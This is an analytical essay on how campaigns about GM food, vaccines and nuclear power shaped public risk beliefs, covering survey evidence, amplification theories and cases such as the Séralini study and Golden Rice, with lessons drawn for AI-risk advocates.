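# When campaigns about risky technologies leave the public with mistaken beliefs, and what AI advocates can learn

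## How to tell whether public beliefs match the evidence

Campaigners, companies and governments all try to influence what people believe about risky technologies. Since the 1970s, activists have campaigned against nuclear power stations, some vaccines, and genetically modified (GM) food, which comes from organisms whose DNA scientists have altered directly. Officials and manufacturers have usually defended these technologies. Many people have at times feared a technology much more than the research justified, and in other cases people accepted official assurances of safety that turned out to be wrong.

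Campaigners for artificial intelligence (AI) safety mainly warn of loss of control, mass-casualty misuse or human extinction, while AI ethics campaigners mainly oppose present harms such as bias, surveillance, poor labour conditions and environmental damage. Both groups may need the public to believe a more serious warning later, so they have a practical reason to study earlier campaigns. To do that, they need a standard for calling a belief mistaken and a way to work out where the mistake came from.

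### Calibrated belief

A belief is calibrated when its strength matches the evidence. Suppose someone gives each of 100 new food additives a 10% chance of proving harmful within twenty years. If about ten prove harmful, the person was well calibrated, even without knowing which ten it would be. If only one does, the person overestimated the danger roughly tenfold. There is excess fear of a technology when a large part of the public believes it is more dangerous than the best evidence supports.

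Suppose a second person declares all 100 additives safe, without qualification. If ten turn out to be harmful, being right about the other ninety looks like a good record, but the person still made an error by leaving out a qualification that the evidence called for. Such blanket trust can last for years before anything exposes it.

The example also shows that a single outcome is weak evidence of whether an estimate was reasonable. If an additive proves harmless, someone who gave it a 10% chance of harm wasn't necessarily wrong, since they expected nine in ten such additives to be harmless. Nobody can run nuclear power a hundred times and count the results, so the practical test for a single technology is whether people's confidence matched the evidence available at the time.

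People may also have nothing like a probability in mind. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011) reports an experiment on a vividly described cancer risk from arsenic in water. The amount people would pay to remove the risk did not change when the risk varied tenfold. In a second experiment, the payment people wanted for accepting a painful but harmless electric shock did not differ between a 1% chance and certainty. Two people who both call a frightening hazard "unsafe" may therefore have very different odds in mind, or no odds at all.

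### Facts and preferences

Only factual beliefs can be miscalibrated. Toxicologists can test whether a variety of GM maize is toxic, but a person who has read every feeding study may still object to one firm controlling the seed that farmers plant, because that is a question about power and livelihoods. Poll answers can mix the two kinds of belief. Someone who dislikes the seed companies may tell a pollster that GM food is unsafe if the questionnaire offers no better way to express disapproval.

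*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) denies that there is a "true" risk which the public then distorts. Technical analysts usually multiply the probability of a harm by its size, so a likely small loss and an unlikely catastrophe can count as equal risks. Most people also care whether they chose the exposure, whether they can do anything about it, and whether the burden is fairly shared. These concerns are a good reason not to call someone irrational for minding a small imposed risk more than a larger chosen one. But people can still be wrong about narrower factual questions, such as how often a food causes cancer, which does not depend on who profits from the food.

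### The Pew surveys and their limits

Researchers often use the expert-public gap, the difference between the share of specialists who hold a view and the share of the public who do, as a rough sign that public beliefs do not match the evidence. Pew Research Center's *Public and Scientists Express Strikingly Different Views about Science-Related Issues* (2015) gives the standard figures. They come from two American surveys conducted in 2014, one of 2,002 adults and one of 3,748 members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a large scientific society.

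| Position | AAAS members | US adults | Gap (points) | Kind of question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM food is generally safe to eat | 88% | 37% | 51 | Fact |
| Favour building more nuclear power plants | 65% | 45% | 20 | Policy |
| Childhood vaccines such as measles, mumps and rubella should be required | 86% | 68% | 18 | Policy |

The gap between scientists and the public on GM food was the largest among the 13 issues that Pew Research Center compared. The gap on vaccine requirements had grown from 13 points in 2009. Pew attributes the change to scientists, whose support for requirements rose from 82% to 86% while public opinion stayed about the same. So a gap can widen without the public becoming more afraid.

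Only the GM question is about a fact. A person may think reactors are safe but oppose new ones because of their cost, or vaccinate all their children but object to compulsory vaccination. The public was also not always the more cautious side, since it was more favourable to offshore oil drilling, by 52% to 32%.

Most of the scientists in the sample were not specialists in the topics Pew asked about. AAAS membership is open to all, and the methods appendix to Pew Research Center's *Public and Scientists' Views on Science and Society* reports a response rate of 18.8% from 19,984 invitations. On nuclear power, the most relevant members were the 130 working engineers and the 138 working physicists and astronomers with doctorates, together about 7% of the sample. Pew Research Center's *An Elaboration of AAAS Scientists' Views* (2015) reports that 79% of the physicists and 75% of the engineers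 favoured more nuclear plants, compared with 65% of all members. Among working biomedical scientists with doctorates, 92% called GM food safe, though Pew cautions that even they may have no special knowledge of GM organisms or vaccines.

Opponents of GM food made the same point in an editorial in GMWatch's *GMO Free USA questions the findings of a survey* (2015), which objects that Pew never tested what its scientists knew about GM organisms. Pew didn't, and the objection would be serious if the 88% were the only evidence of safety. But the US National Academies reviewed the research directly and found no persuasive evidence that GM crops had harmed health or the environment, as Collins reported in *Do Scientists Understand Genetically Modified Foods?*. For GM food, the survey is a convenient summary of a conclusion supported by other research.

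It is less clear how to interpret the public's 37%. Another 57% called GM food generally unsafe, but Pew Research Center's *5 key findings on what Americans and scientists think about science* also reports that 67% thought scientists lacked a clear understanding of the health effects of GM crops. Some of the people who answered "unsafe" may have meant that nobody knows yet whether the food is safe. That belief still conflicts with the evidence, but it is a milder mistake than believing the food is poisonous and might need a different remedy.

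The worst flaw in using the gap between public and expert beliefs as a measure is that experts can be wrong. If officials and their scientific advisers are overconfident and the public believes them, the gap is zero even though everyone is miscalibrated. These comparisons will therefore often miss blanket trust. The measure also doesn't work where specialists disagree, as they do about AI catastrophe.

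### Why public belief departs from the evidence

Some hazards frighten people more than their death tolls would predict. *Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987) traces much of the difference to two clusters of traits, dread and unfamiliarity. Dread is high when people feel they cannot control a hazard and think it could kill many at once. Unfamiliarity is high when a hazard is new and its effects are invisible or delayed. These traits also affect how people interpret an accident. Kasperson and colleagues, who build on Slovic's work, observe that a train wreck that kills many people may cause little disturbance beyond the victims' families and friends, because people feel they understand trains. But a small accident at a reactor or a genetics laboratory can alarm a whole country if people take it as a sign of worse to come.

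Social amplification of risk is the process by which media, campaigns and institutions make a hazard seem larger or smaller. Kasperson and colleagues describe information about a hazard passing through "stations" such as the scientists who assess it, public agencies, the news media, activist groups and circles of friends. At each station, people filter the information and add their own interpretation. Heavy coverage can raise perceived risk whether or not it is accurate, and so can open dispute among experts. The public's reaction then has its own consequences, which may spread far from the original event, even without a campaign. When Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination, worldwide consumption of the cheese fell by more than 25%, and the French producers who had at first welcomed their rivals' trouble lost sales too. Public concern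 can also be low when a hazard is serious. Kasperson and colleagues list indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt as serious hazards that aroused relatively little public interest.

The 1988 article proposed a framework, and most of the testing came later. One early test, *Social amplification of risk: the media and public response*, used a database of 128 hazard events to compare the roles of physical harm, media coverage and public perception. Amplification substantially affected the events' social and economic impact, but it varied systematically with the characteristics of the risks. This counts against the idea that a skilled campaigner can make the public afraid of anything.

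*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how alarm about a risk can spread. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. An availability cascade begins when some people voice alarm, usually after a striking event. Others who know little about the matter adopt the belief because those around them seem to hold it. Still others go along to avoid disapproval, whatever they privately think. Each person who speaks up makes the danger easier to call to mind, and so more plausible to the next person. Because some people hide their doubts, public talk during a scare may overstate how much people privately believe.

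Kuran and Sunstein call people who try to set off availability cascades "availability entrepreneurs". They find them in business and government as well as in activist groups. Companies that want limits on lawsuits, for instance, publicise the most extravagant damages awards. Kuran and Sunstein write that availability campaigns often do good by forcing debate on neglected problems. But the same process also works for false alarms, and the resulting error may last indefinitely.

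How long a mistaken belief lasts depends partly on whom people still trust. Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, argues that distrust is central to conflicts over risk and rejects the explanation that the public is ignorant or irrational. People tend to lose trust faster than they gain it, a pattern called trust asymmetry, partly because an accident or a lie is a definite event that journalists can report, while another year of safe operation is hardly news. However, two later surveys in *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) gave evidence that the effect of news depends on people's existing trust in the nuclear or food industry as well as on whether the news is good or bad. People may therefore go on trusting an institution after bad news if they trusted it already, and may give little credit for good news to one they distrust.

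The last of these ideas concerns group loyalty. Kahan (2015), in *What is the “science of science communication”?*, argues that positions on factual questions sometimes become "badges of loyalty to opposing groups". People then assess evidence in whatever way keeps them in good standing with their own side. In one experiment, Kahan and two co-authors showed a large sample of American adults the credentials of eminent scientists and varied each scientist's position on climate change, nuclear waste or gun control. Participants were much more likely to accept a scientist as an expert when that position matched the prevailing view in their own cultural group. Better understanding of science does not remove this effect, and on climate change, the members of opposing groups who scored highest on science comprehension disagreed the most.

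Kahan stresses that his theory has a limited range, because most risks never divide people by group. It also explains division better than it explains fear that both sides share. Agri-Pulse (2015), a farming news service, reported from the Pew data that Republicans and Democrats differed little on GM food, and that most people in both parties did not regard it as safe. In the United States at least, party loyalty therefore explains little of the gap on GM food, the widest of Pew's 13. When a belief does become a badge of group membership, that affects what a survey measures. A commentary on the Pew results by the Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan's research group, points out that people's answers about human evolution are unrelated to how much they know about evolutionary science.

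### Finding out whether a campaign was the cause

A weakness of all these ideas is that they are easy to apply after the fact. Kahan lists availability cascades among the mechanisms that any imaginative writer can use to build a scientific-sounding account of a controversy, and warns that without testing, understanding will "drown in a sea of just-so stories". It is especially easy to say that a campaign misled the public, because a campaign, an accident, heavy press coverage and a clumsy official response often arrive within months of one another. Campaigners seize on accidents, journalists quote campaigners, and officials react to the journalists. Public unease may even have led to the campaign, since a group with little money has good reason to choose an issue that already worries people.

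The simplest way to check whether a campaign caused public concern is to look at when the concern arose. Surveys that repeat the same question are most useful for this if they began before the campaign. If concern was already high then, the campaign did not create it. If concern stayed flat through years of campaigning and jumped in the month of an accident, the accident is the more likely cause, though the campaign may have taught people how to interpret it. Testing whether the campaign had that effect requires comparing places, ideally countries whose newspapers covered the same accident in the same way but whose campaigns differed greatly in size.

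Researchers can also compare similar products. American states fought over requiring the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), but they had accepted the hepatitis B vaccine, which also protects against a sexually transmitted virus that can cause cancer. *A Tale of Two Vaccines* (Kahan and Landrum, 2017) attributes the difference to decisions by the HPV vaccine's manufacturer that pushed its approval into partisan legislatures. A researcher who studied only the HPV vaccine might easily have blamed the activists.

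Experiments can isolate one influence at a time. *Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk* (Sandman, Miller and colleagues, 1993) reports three experiments in which people read invented news stories about a local hazard. In two of them, readers of stories about angry, distrustful public meetings rated the risk higher than readers of stories without the conflict, although the information about the risk was the same. Kahan describes a similar test of advocacy, in which American and British participants judged the validity of a piece of climate evidence. Those who first read about cutting carbon emissions were more polarised than a control group, while polarisation dissipated among those who first read about plans to study geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate). Such experiments show that a message or an official's behaviour can change beliefs,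 but not that a real campaign did so against competing messages over several years.

The content of a mistaken belief can help show whether a campaign caused it. If the campaign spread a specific false claim that no official or scientist was making, and that claim later appears in surveys mainly among people the campaign reached, the evidence for a link is fairly strong. General unease is harder to trace because it could have many sources. To show that the mistake lasted, researchers also need surveys from years after the campaign ended, in places where no new accident has revived the fear.

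## Genetically modified food: the European campaign and its effects over thirty years

European opposition to GM food rose sharply between 1996 and 1999. In those three years large supermarkets dropped GM ingredients and EU governments stopped approving new GM crops. European farmers have grown few GM crops since, with about 0.1 million hectares in 2018 compared with more than 70 million in the United States. Eurobarometer, the EU's programme of opinion surveys, asked about biotechnology in 1991, 1993, 1996, 1999, 2002 and 2005, so we can see roughly when opinion changed and ask how much of the change campaigners caused.

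### From the first imports to the moratorium

Scientists spliced new genes into bacteria in 1973 and produced the first GM plants in the early 1980s. European environmental groups and Green parties soon questioned whether the technology was safe, but in the mid-1980s most people did not know what it was. The EU had no rules on it until 1990. From February 1996, two British supermarket chains sold tinned purée made from GM tomatoes. It was clearly labelled and cheaper than ordinary purée, and shoppers bought it readily.

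The first American GM soybeans reached Europe later that year, mixed with ordinary ones. A large share of processed food contains soya, so shoppers could not spot or avoid the GM ingredient, and it gave them no noticeable benefit. Two pieces of news made the timing worse. In March 1996 the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably killed people, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe. In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Accounts of the dispute often treat both as trigger events, meaning accidents, scandals or announcements after which opinion on a technology shifts quickly, although neither concerned the safety of soya.

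Campaigners built on the attention with small, theatrical protests, which some opponents of AI have since studied as a model. One group dressed as superheroes to take over the offices of Monsanto, the American company that developed the soybeans, and another protested naked at the World Food Summit. "Frankenfood" became a common slogan. Environmentalists allied with consumer groups, religious organisations and farmers, and together they outdid a much richer industry. Monsanto spent $5 million on a single European advertising campaign in 1998.

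The campaigners also pressured shops, which had more to lose from a boycott than from switching suppliers. Between March 1998 and the spring of 1999, all the major British supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own products. From 1997 several countries banned crops that the EU had already approved, often with Green or other sympathetic politicians in office, and in June 1999 five governments said they would block any new approvals. The halt in approvals became known as the de facto moratorium, because the EU never passed a law to create it. Hellemans's *Consumer Fear Cancels European GM Research* dates it to 1998, when approvals stopped, while other accounts date it to the 1999 declaration. Approvals resumed in 2004, under stricter rules on labelling and tracing.

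### Why opinion shifted

Opposition to GM food rose sharply between the 1996 and 1999 rounds of Eurobarometer, from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain. Times Higher Education's *Lack of information and public scepticism on agricultural biotechnology* reports, from the 2002 round, that support for GM crops fell between 1996 and 1999 in every EU country except Spain and Austria. Austria's public was already among the most hostile in Europe, so support there had little room to fall.

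It is harder to say what caused the change. Eurobarometer interviewed people in the autumn of 1996 and again at the end of 1999, and everything from Dolly to the supermarket withdrawals happened in between. The mad cow announcement came before the first survey, so it cannot explain the later rise by itself, though it may have made people more likely to doubt the next official assurance about food. Times Higher Education's *Getting to the root of European opposition to GMOs* (2003) describes a report in which INRA, the French agricultural research institute, attributed the opposition to fears about food safety and growing distrust of agribusiness, and identified the timing of GM food's arrival as a key factor.

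News coverage also grew and became more hostile in these years, but journalists were partly reporting what campaigners did. In many countries opposition was substantial before the campaign peaked. Half of Greeks, for example, were already against GM food in 1996. Campaigners are therefore unlikely to have created the unease. They probably helped turn it into firm opposition, and they certainly gave supermarkets and ministers a reason to act on it.

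The United States had no moratorium, and its shops did not generally withdraw GM food, yet 57% of Americans in the Pew survey called it generally unsafe. American activists did campaign, especially for labelling, so advocacy may have contributed to this view. But the comparison suggests that people can come to fear GM food without a campaign like Europe's.

### Two studies on rats

Campaigners needed evidence that GM food was harmful, and twice they relied heavily on experiments too weak to provide it. In August 1998 Arpad Pusztai, a biochemist at the Rowett Institute in Scotland, said on British television, before publishing the data, that rats fed GM potatoes had suffered stunted growth and weakened immunity. The potatoes were an experimental variety, not on sale, modified to produce an insecticidal protein from snowdrops. The institute suspended Pusztai within days, which made many people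 suspect a cover-up. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, reviewed the work in 1999 and found flaws in its design, execution and analysis, including small groups of rats and poorly matched diets. *The Lancet* published part of the research later that year, reporting changes in the lining of the rats' guts, and explained that publication was not an endorsement.

The supermarket chain Iceland announced in March 1998 that it was withdrawing GM ingredients, five months before Pusztai's television interview. The campaign group GMWatch still credits his findings with prompting the removal of GM ingredients from British and then European food, in a movement led by Iceland. The affair may well have hurried the other chains along, but the removal had already begun.

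The second case followed in September 2012, when Gilles-Éric Séralini, a molecular biologist at the University of Caen, and several colleagues published a two-year experiment on 200 rats. Some ate maize that Monsanto had modified to survive its weedkiller Roundup, and others drank water containing Roundup. They reported more tumours and earlier deaths in these rats than in the controls, and newspapers around the world printed their photographs of rats with enormous tumours. Journalists who wanted to see the paper in advance had to agree not to show it to other scientists, so the first reports carried almost no independent comment.

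The study used only ten rats of each sex in each group, from a strain in which many animals develop tumours with age whatever they eat. In groups that small, chance can easily produce a difference of several tumours. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU's scientific adviser on food risks, concluded within weeks that the experiment could not support the paper's claims. The journal retracted the paper in November 2013. Its editor found no sign of fraud but judged the results inconclusive, and another journal republished the paper in 2014. An EU-funded team later fed the same type of maize to much larger groups of rats for two years and found no harm.

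By then Kenya had banned imports of GM food, citing the study. The ban began in November 2012 and lasted almost ten years. The episode is one of the clearer cases of advocacy spreading a specific error, because the study's claim had an identifiable source, most specialists rejected it at once, and a government acted on it anyway.

### The evidence on safety

The most thorough review, published by the National Academies in 2016, found no persuasive evidence that GM crops had harmed health. The review committee examined some 900 studies, including animal feeding trials and chemical comparisons of GM and conventional crops. It also compared long-term disease trends in North America, where people had eaten GM food since the mid-1990s, with trends in Britain and western Europe, where they had eaten very little of it. If GM food were a substantial cause of cancer, kidney disease, obesity or allergies,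 rates in the two regions should have diverged after 1996, but they did not. The comparison could not rule out a small effect, because the two populations differ in many other ways.

The committee declined to judge the technology as a whole. It argued that regulators should judge each new crop by its properties, whichever method produced it, and it described the spread of herbicide-resistant weeds as a major agricultural problem. Some critics have asked for similar caution. *Are GM food opponents stupid?* (Robinson, 2019), an article for GMWatch, quotes Belinda Martineau, a scientist who worked on early GM food. She objects that nobody can know whether all past, present and future products of any technology are safe. She is correct, and believing that no GM food could ever be harmful would be blanket trust.

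Robinson goes much further and denies that scientists agree even about existing foods. The article cites a statement with more than 300 signatories and a review by the biologist Sheldon Krimsky listing 26 feeding studies that had found problems. A list of worrying results is weak evidence when hundreds of other studies exist, because some experiments will show a difference by chance, and small ones often will. Better experiments are a stronger test, and they have not found the same harm in the foods people actually eat. The belief that these foods are dangerous is therefore excess fear.

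### What opponents know

In 2019 the psychologist Philip Fernbach and four colleagues published a study of how knowledge relates to this fear. In their main survey, 501 American adults rated their opposition to GM food, their concern about it and their understanding of it on seven-point scales. They then answered 15 true-or-false questions on general science, five of them about genetics. Stronger opponents scored lower on the quiz but rated their own understanding higher. Each extra point of opposition was associated with a quiz score 1.35 points lower, on a scale from −45 to 45, and a self-rating about a quarter of a point higher. The most opposed therefore scored about eight points lower on the quiz, on average, than the least opposed.

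A second survey covered 540 Americans, 500 French people and 519 Germans. In all three countries, stronger opponents of genetically modified food rated their own knowledge higher. They also scored lower on the quiz, but the differences in France and Germany were too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers also found in Eurobarometer's 2005 data that stronger opponents knew less in 20 of 25 countries, although the correlations were weak, at −0.16 in France and −0.18 in Germany. A parallel survey on climate change found no significant relationship.

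Robinson raises several objections to this research, some of them from Tom Wakeford, a specialist in public engagement with science. Wakeford argues that a quiz on whether electrons are smaller than atoms does not measure what people understand about GM food, which includes who is providing the information and what they stand to gain. He suggests that people with a narrow scientific education might accept GM food because they know less about its politics. He also distrusts samples recruited online. Robinson complains that the word "extreme" makes strong opponents sound like fanatics, and that much less attention went to the finding that 91% of the sample opposed GM food at least to some degree.

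The point about the quiz is fair, because the questions tested basic science and not the literature on GM safety. The complaint about sampling is weaker, because the researchers matched their main sample to the American population on several characteristics and found a similar pattern in other samples. They had also anticipated the argument that opponents are not thinking about safety. In another survey, of 537 Americans, they asked people with any concern to choose their main reason, and 73% chose food safety or health. The most extreme opponents were more likely than moderates to give that reason.

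Robinson also disputes what follows from the results, quoting Michael Antoniou, a molecular geneticist who took part in *GM Nation?*, a public debate that the British government sponsored in 2002 and 2003. According to Antoniou, participants became more worried as they learned more. The Fernbach surveys cannot contradict this, because they measured knowledge and opposition at one moment and did not teach respondents anything. They show that many strong opponents overrate their knowledge, but not whether a lesson in genetics would reassure them. The researchers suspect that overconfident people would be slow to learn.

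### Control and consent

Many opponents reply that they never based their case on GM food being poisonous. They object to a few companies owning the seed, to farmers losing control of what they plant, and to companies putting a new ingredient into food without asking the people who would eat it. European surveys support part of this reply. FoodNavigator's *Europeans still largely oppose GMOs, says new report* (2006) summarises the 2005 Eurobarometer, in which 58% opposed GM food. Respondents widely saw it as useless, morally unacceptable and risky for society, yet they generally supported biotechnology in medicine. A simple fear of genetic engineering would not explain that difference. People seem to have considered what they would gain from the technology, which in the case of soya was very little.

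Ipsos' *GM Food*, a British poll taken straight after *GM Nation?*, found opinions less settled than the public meetings suggested. In the poll, 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% did neither. Although 85% thought too little was known about the long-term health effects, 56% agreed that GM crops could benefit people in developing countries. Hellemans reports that 79% of people surveyed in countries then joining the EU, and 86% in existing member states, wanted GM food introduced only if it was proven safe. If that view is mistaken, it is because it demands a standard of proof that nobody has met for conventional food either.

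But political objections cannot explain the whole gap between experts and the public. In the Fernbach survey, 73% of American opponents chose safety when they had to give a single main reason. There is no equally direct figure for Europe. Campaigners could have argued about patents and consent without mentioning tumours, and the retraction of the Séralini paper would not have weakened those arguments.

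### Labels in Vermont

If lack of consent drives some of the opposition, telling people what is in their food might reduce it. The industry and many scientists feared that labels would increase it. In 2012 the board of the American Association for the Advancement of Science argued that a compulsory label would mislead and alarm shoppers. In July 2016 Vermont became the only American state to put a compulsory labelling law into effect, which required packets of genetically modified food to say "produced with genetic engineering" or something similar.

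Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018), in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, used the introduction of labels in Vermont as a natural experiment. They combined answers from 7,871 people in Vermont and the rest of the country, collected in three rounds before the labels appeared and two after. They compared how opposition changed in Vermont with how it changed elsewhere, a method called difference-in-differences. Their headline result is that labelling reduced opposition by 19%.

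The 19% figure is the fall in the average opposition score, on a scale from 1 to 5, not the share of opponents who changed their minds. In the model behind this figure, labels lowered the score by 0.59 points. In simpler models, they lowered it by 0.26 to 0.28 points. The larger estimate comes from a model that allows Vermont and the rest of the country to follow different trends. Opposition in Vermont had been rising before the labels, so that model compares the later surveys with a continued rise that might not have happened without the labels.

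The two groups also answered different questions. Interviewers telephoned Vermonters and asked whether they supported or opposed GM organisms in the food supply. Respondents to the national survey reported online how concerned they were that GM food was a health hazard. Comparing changes removes any constant difference between the questions, but the same news could still affect answers to the two questions differently.

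Kolodinsky and Lusk also publish the averages for each round, which make the effect look less durable than their headline result does. Average opposition in Vermont rose from 3.74 in March 2014 to 4.01 in March 2016. It fell to 3.47 in November 2016, after the labels appeared, but was back at 3.72 by March 2017. The national average was 3.19 in both March 2014 and March 2017, so Vermont hardly changed relative to the rest of the country over the three years. The labels may have had a real effect that faded, perhaps because a federal law replaced Vermont's within weeks and some labels later disappeared.

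Even so, the study is good evidence against the prediction that labels would frighten people. Opposition did not rise when shoppers saw a plain statement on real packets. Kolodinsky and Lusk suggest that labels may give people a sense of control, though they did not test this. Europe's experience with unlabelled soya was much worse than Vermont's with labels, which is relevant to anyone deciding whether to disclose an unpopular fact.

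### Whether the fear lasted

European opposition to GM food lasted beyond the events of the late 1990s. In Britain, however, *Climate change for biotechnology?* (Gaskell, Allum and colleagues, 2003) found more optimism about biotechnology and less opposition to its use in food and farming after 1999. GMWatch's *Eurobarometer*, a summary of the 2010 biotechnology survey, reports that support for GM food across Europe declined between 1996 and 2010, when only 5% were strongly in favour. Support fell even in Spain, where farmers grow GM maize commercially.

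European concern about GM food seems to have fallen sharply after 2010. ISAAA, which promotes biotech crops, said in *2019 Eurobarometer Reveals Most Europeans Hardly Care About GMOs* (2019) that concern had "more than halved in nine years", from 66% to 27%. EFSA, which commissioned the survey, concluded more mildly in *Europeans on today’s food issues* that Europeans seemed less concerned about GM organisms than before.

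But the question had changed. The 2010 survey asked how worried people were about each item on a list, and Faunalytics' *Special Eurobarometer* shows that the 66% combines the "very worried" and the "fairly worried". The later surveys first asked which topics people had heard of, and then which of those concerned them most. People who had not heard of GM ingredients could no longer choose them, and those who were fairly worried about GM food but more worried about pesticides might leave it out. The 2022 and 2025 editions of Eurobarometer's *Food safety in the EU* kept the new format.

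| Year | What the figure measures | GM ingredients | Antibiotic, hormone or steroid residues in meat | Had heard of GM ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Very or fairly worried | 66% | 70% | Not comparable |
| 2019 | Chosen as a top concern | 27% | 44% | 60% |
| 2022 | Chosen as a top concern | 26% | 39% | 56% |
| 2025 | Chosen as a top concern | 25% | 36% | 59% |

Concern about residues in meat also appears to fall sharply between 2010 and 2019, as we would expect if the new question lowered every figure. But the figure for GM ingredients fell more steeply, from 4 points behind residues in 2010 to 17 points behind in 2019. GM food therefore probably did move down the list of concerns, though we can't tell how far. The question format has stayed the same since 2019, and the figure has barely changed. Among people who had heard of GM ingredients, roughly 42% chose them as a top concern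 in 2025, compared with about 45% in 2019. In Bulgaria, they were the most common concern in 2025, at 43%.

When interviewers asked people to name their worries without showing them a list, about 3% mentioned GM food in 2022 and 6% in 2025, although the 2025 category also included biotechnology more generally. Most Europeans evidently do not think about the subject much, but a large minority still choose it when it is on a list.

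GMWatch argues instead that the figures are lower because supermarkets removed GM ingredients and the law requires labels on any that remain, so people have nothing to worry about in practice. It compares this to lead in paint, where low concern does not mean that people now accept lead. This is a good argument about how to read the survey, because someone who believes GM food is poisonous but never expects to eat it may well choose pesticides as a concern instead. The food-safety surveys since 2019 measure which food risks people are thinking about, so they cannot show that beliefs about GM food have become more accurate.

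GMWatch has a weaker case when it uses the 2019 results to argue that education does not reduce hostility. Concern was 30% among people who stayed in education until at least age 20, and 19% among those who left by 15. But people could choose only topics they had heard of, and those with more education had heard of more topics. In 2025, 67% of the first group knew about GM ingredients, against 47% of the second. This difference in awareness could alone explain much of the difference in concern.

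### Gene-edited plants

European law on GM food has begun to relax, although public opinion has not clearly softened. In June 2026 the EU adopted a regulation on new genomic techniques. These are mostly forms of gene editing, which changes a plant's own DNA at a chosen place, often without adding genes from another species. Edited plants that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding are now exempt from most of the GM rules, while other edited plants remain subject to them. This distinction is close to what the National Academies recommended, since it depends more on the resulting plant than on the method.

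Europeans have so far shown little alarm about gene editing. In 2025, 37% of Europeans had heard of new biotechnology in food production, such as genome editing, and 9% chose it as a top concern. In 2019, when the survey asked only about genome editing, the figures were 22% and 4%. Concern has risen with awareness, but among people who know of the technology it remains well below concern about GM ingredients.

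GMWatch predicted in 2019 that concern would grow if gene-edited ingredients entered food without safety checks or labels, because people would see them as "hidden GMOs". The new regulation will test this prediction, because it requires labels on seed from the exempted plants but not on food made from them. The modified soya that arrived in 1996 was also unlabelled. Regulators who are confident that a product is safe have reason to see a label as pointless, but shoppers who discover the ingredient later may think it was hidden from them.

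### Golden Rice

Rejecting GM food did most consumers in Europe little harm, since they had plenty of alternatives. More is at stake with Golden Rice, which scientists modified to produce beta-carotene, a pigment the body turns into vitamin A. Lack of the vitamin blinds and kills young children in countries where poor families eat little besides rice. Researchers announced the first version in 2000, and public institutions developed it, aiming to let small farmers grow it without paying a licence fee.

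In July 2021, the Philippines became the first country to approve commercial planting of Golden Rice. Greenpeace, the farmers' network MASIPAG and others went to court. In April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permits for Golden Rice and for an insect-resistant GM aubergine, and in August it refused to reconsider. The court cited conflicting scientific opinions and required more proof of safety before planting could continue. It did not find that the rice was harmful. The government agencies behind the crop took the case to the Supreme Court.

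Greenpeace says that farmers who grow organic or traditional varieties could lose their certification, and so their income, if GM rice mixed with their own. It also argues that varied diets are a better remedy for malnutrition than one altered crop. Supporters reply that vitamin-deficient families cannot afford varied diets, which is why the researchers chose rice. In 2016, more than 100 Nobel laureates urged Greenpeace to end its opposition. By 2018, food regulators in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States had all accepted Golden Rice as safe to eat. After the 2024 ruling, the agricultural economist Matin Qaim, who sits on the board that promotes the rice, warned that thousands of children would die as a result.

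Opposition and technical problems both delayed Golden Rice, so neither side's account of the delay is complete. Opponents destroyed a Philippine trial plot in 2013 and later won in court, but early versions of the rice contained too little beta-carotene, and a promising later one gave poor yields. The number of deaths is a projection, because no country has grown enough Golden Rice to measure its effect on children's health. The farmers' worry about mixed seed is a real concern about livelihoods, which a court could address with rules on planting distances or compensation. The claim that the rice may be unsafe to eat has much less evidence behind it, but doubt about safety led the court to stop the planting.

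## Nuclear power: accidents, campaigns and a partial recovery of support

Campaigners against GM food had no disaster to point to, but campaigners against nuclear power had three, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. They could also quote years of official reassurances about radiation, some of which were wrong. American officials began giving these before the country had any commercial power reactors.

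### The Atomic Energy Commission's reassurances

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to run the American nuclear programme, which then mostly meant weapons. A 1954 law gave it two more jobs, promoting commercial nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards. In their official history, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, Walker and Wellock (2010) conclude that these jobs were incompatible, and that the AEC gradually lost credibility on safety because it put weapons and promotion first.

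The earliest reassurances concerned weapons tests. In January 1951 the AEC posted handbills around its new test site in Nevada, promising "no danger" outside the site's boundaries. Mojave Project's *Downwind Upshot-Knothole*, a fiercely critical account, quotes the handbill and describes how, two years later, a test called Harry dropped heavy fallout on St George, a Utah town of about 4,500 people. Many residents had already been outdoors in the worst of the fallout by the time the AEC's monitor there could get a warning out.

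In April 1955 Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, said that fallout from Nevada had "barely added" to natural radiation, according to a news report headed *Dangers from Tests*. This was roughly right for the average American's whole-body exposure. But cows that grazed on contaminated grass passed radioactive iodine into their milk. Iodine collects in the thyroid, so children who drank a lot of fresh milk received much larger doses there. In 1997 the US National Cancer Institute estimated that the Nevada tests would eventually cause about 11,000 to 212,000 thyroid cancers, most of them curable. People who accepted Strauss's statement trusted the tests completely.

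The AEC's leaders were more guarded about reactors. Walker and Wellock report that these leaders thought a disastrous accident was unlikely but possible, and that Strauss's prediction of electricity "too cheap to meter" was not the AEC's view. Still, the AEC worried that strict rules would drive companies away. In 1956 it let a group of utilities start building an experimental reactor on Lake Erie, although its own safety advisers had reservations. Ten years later, part of the reactor's fuel melted, without harming the public.

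Campaigners accused the AEC of hiding bad news, and they were sometimes right. In 1965 the AEC chose not to publish an updated study of a worst-case accident, whose draft results were much worse than those published in 1957. It released the papers in 1973, after critics threatened to sue. Public hearings in 1972 revealed that some of the AEC's own experts doubted that emergency cooling systems would work. By 1974, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted separate agencies to promote and regulate it. Congress abolished the AEC, and the NRC took over regulation in January 1975.

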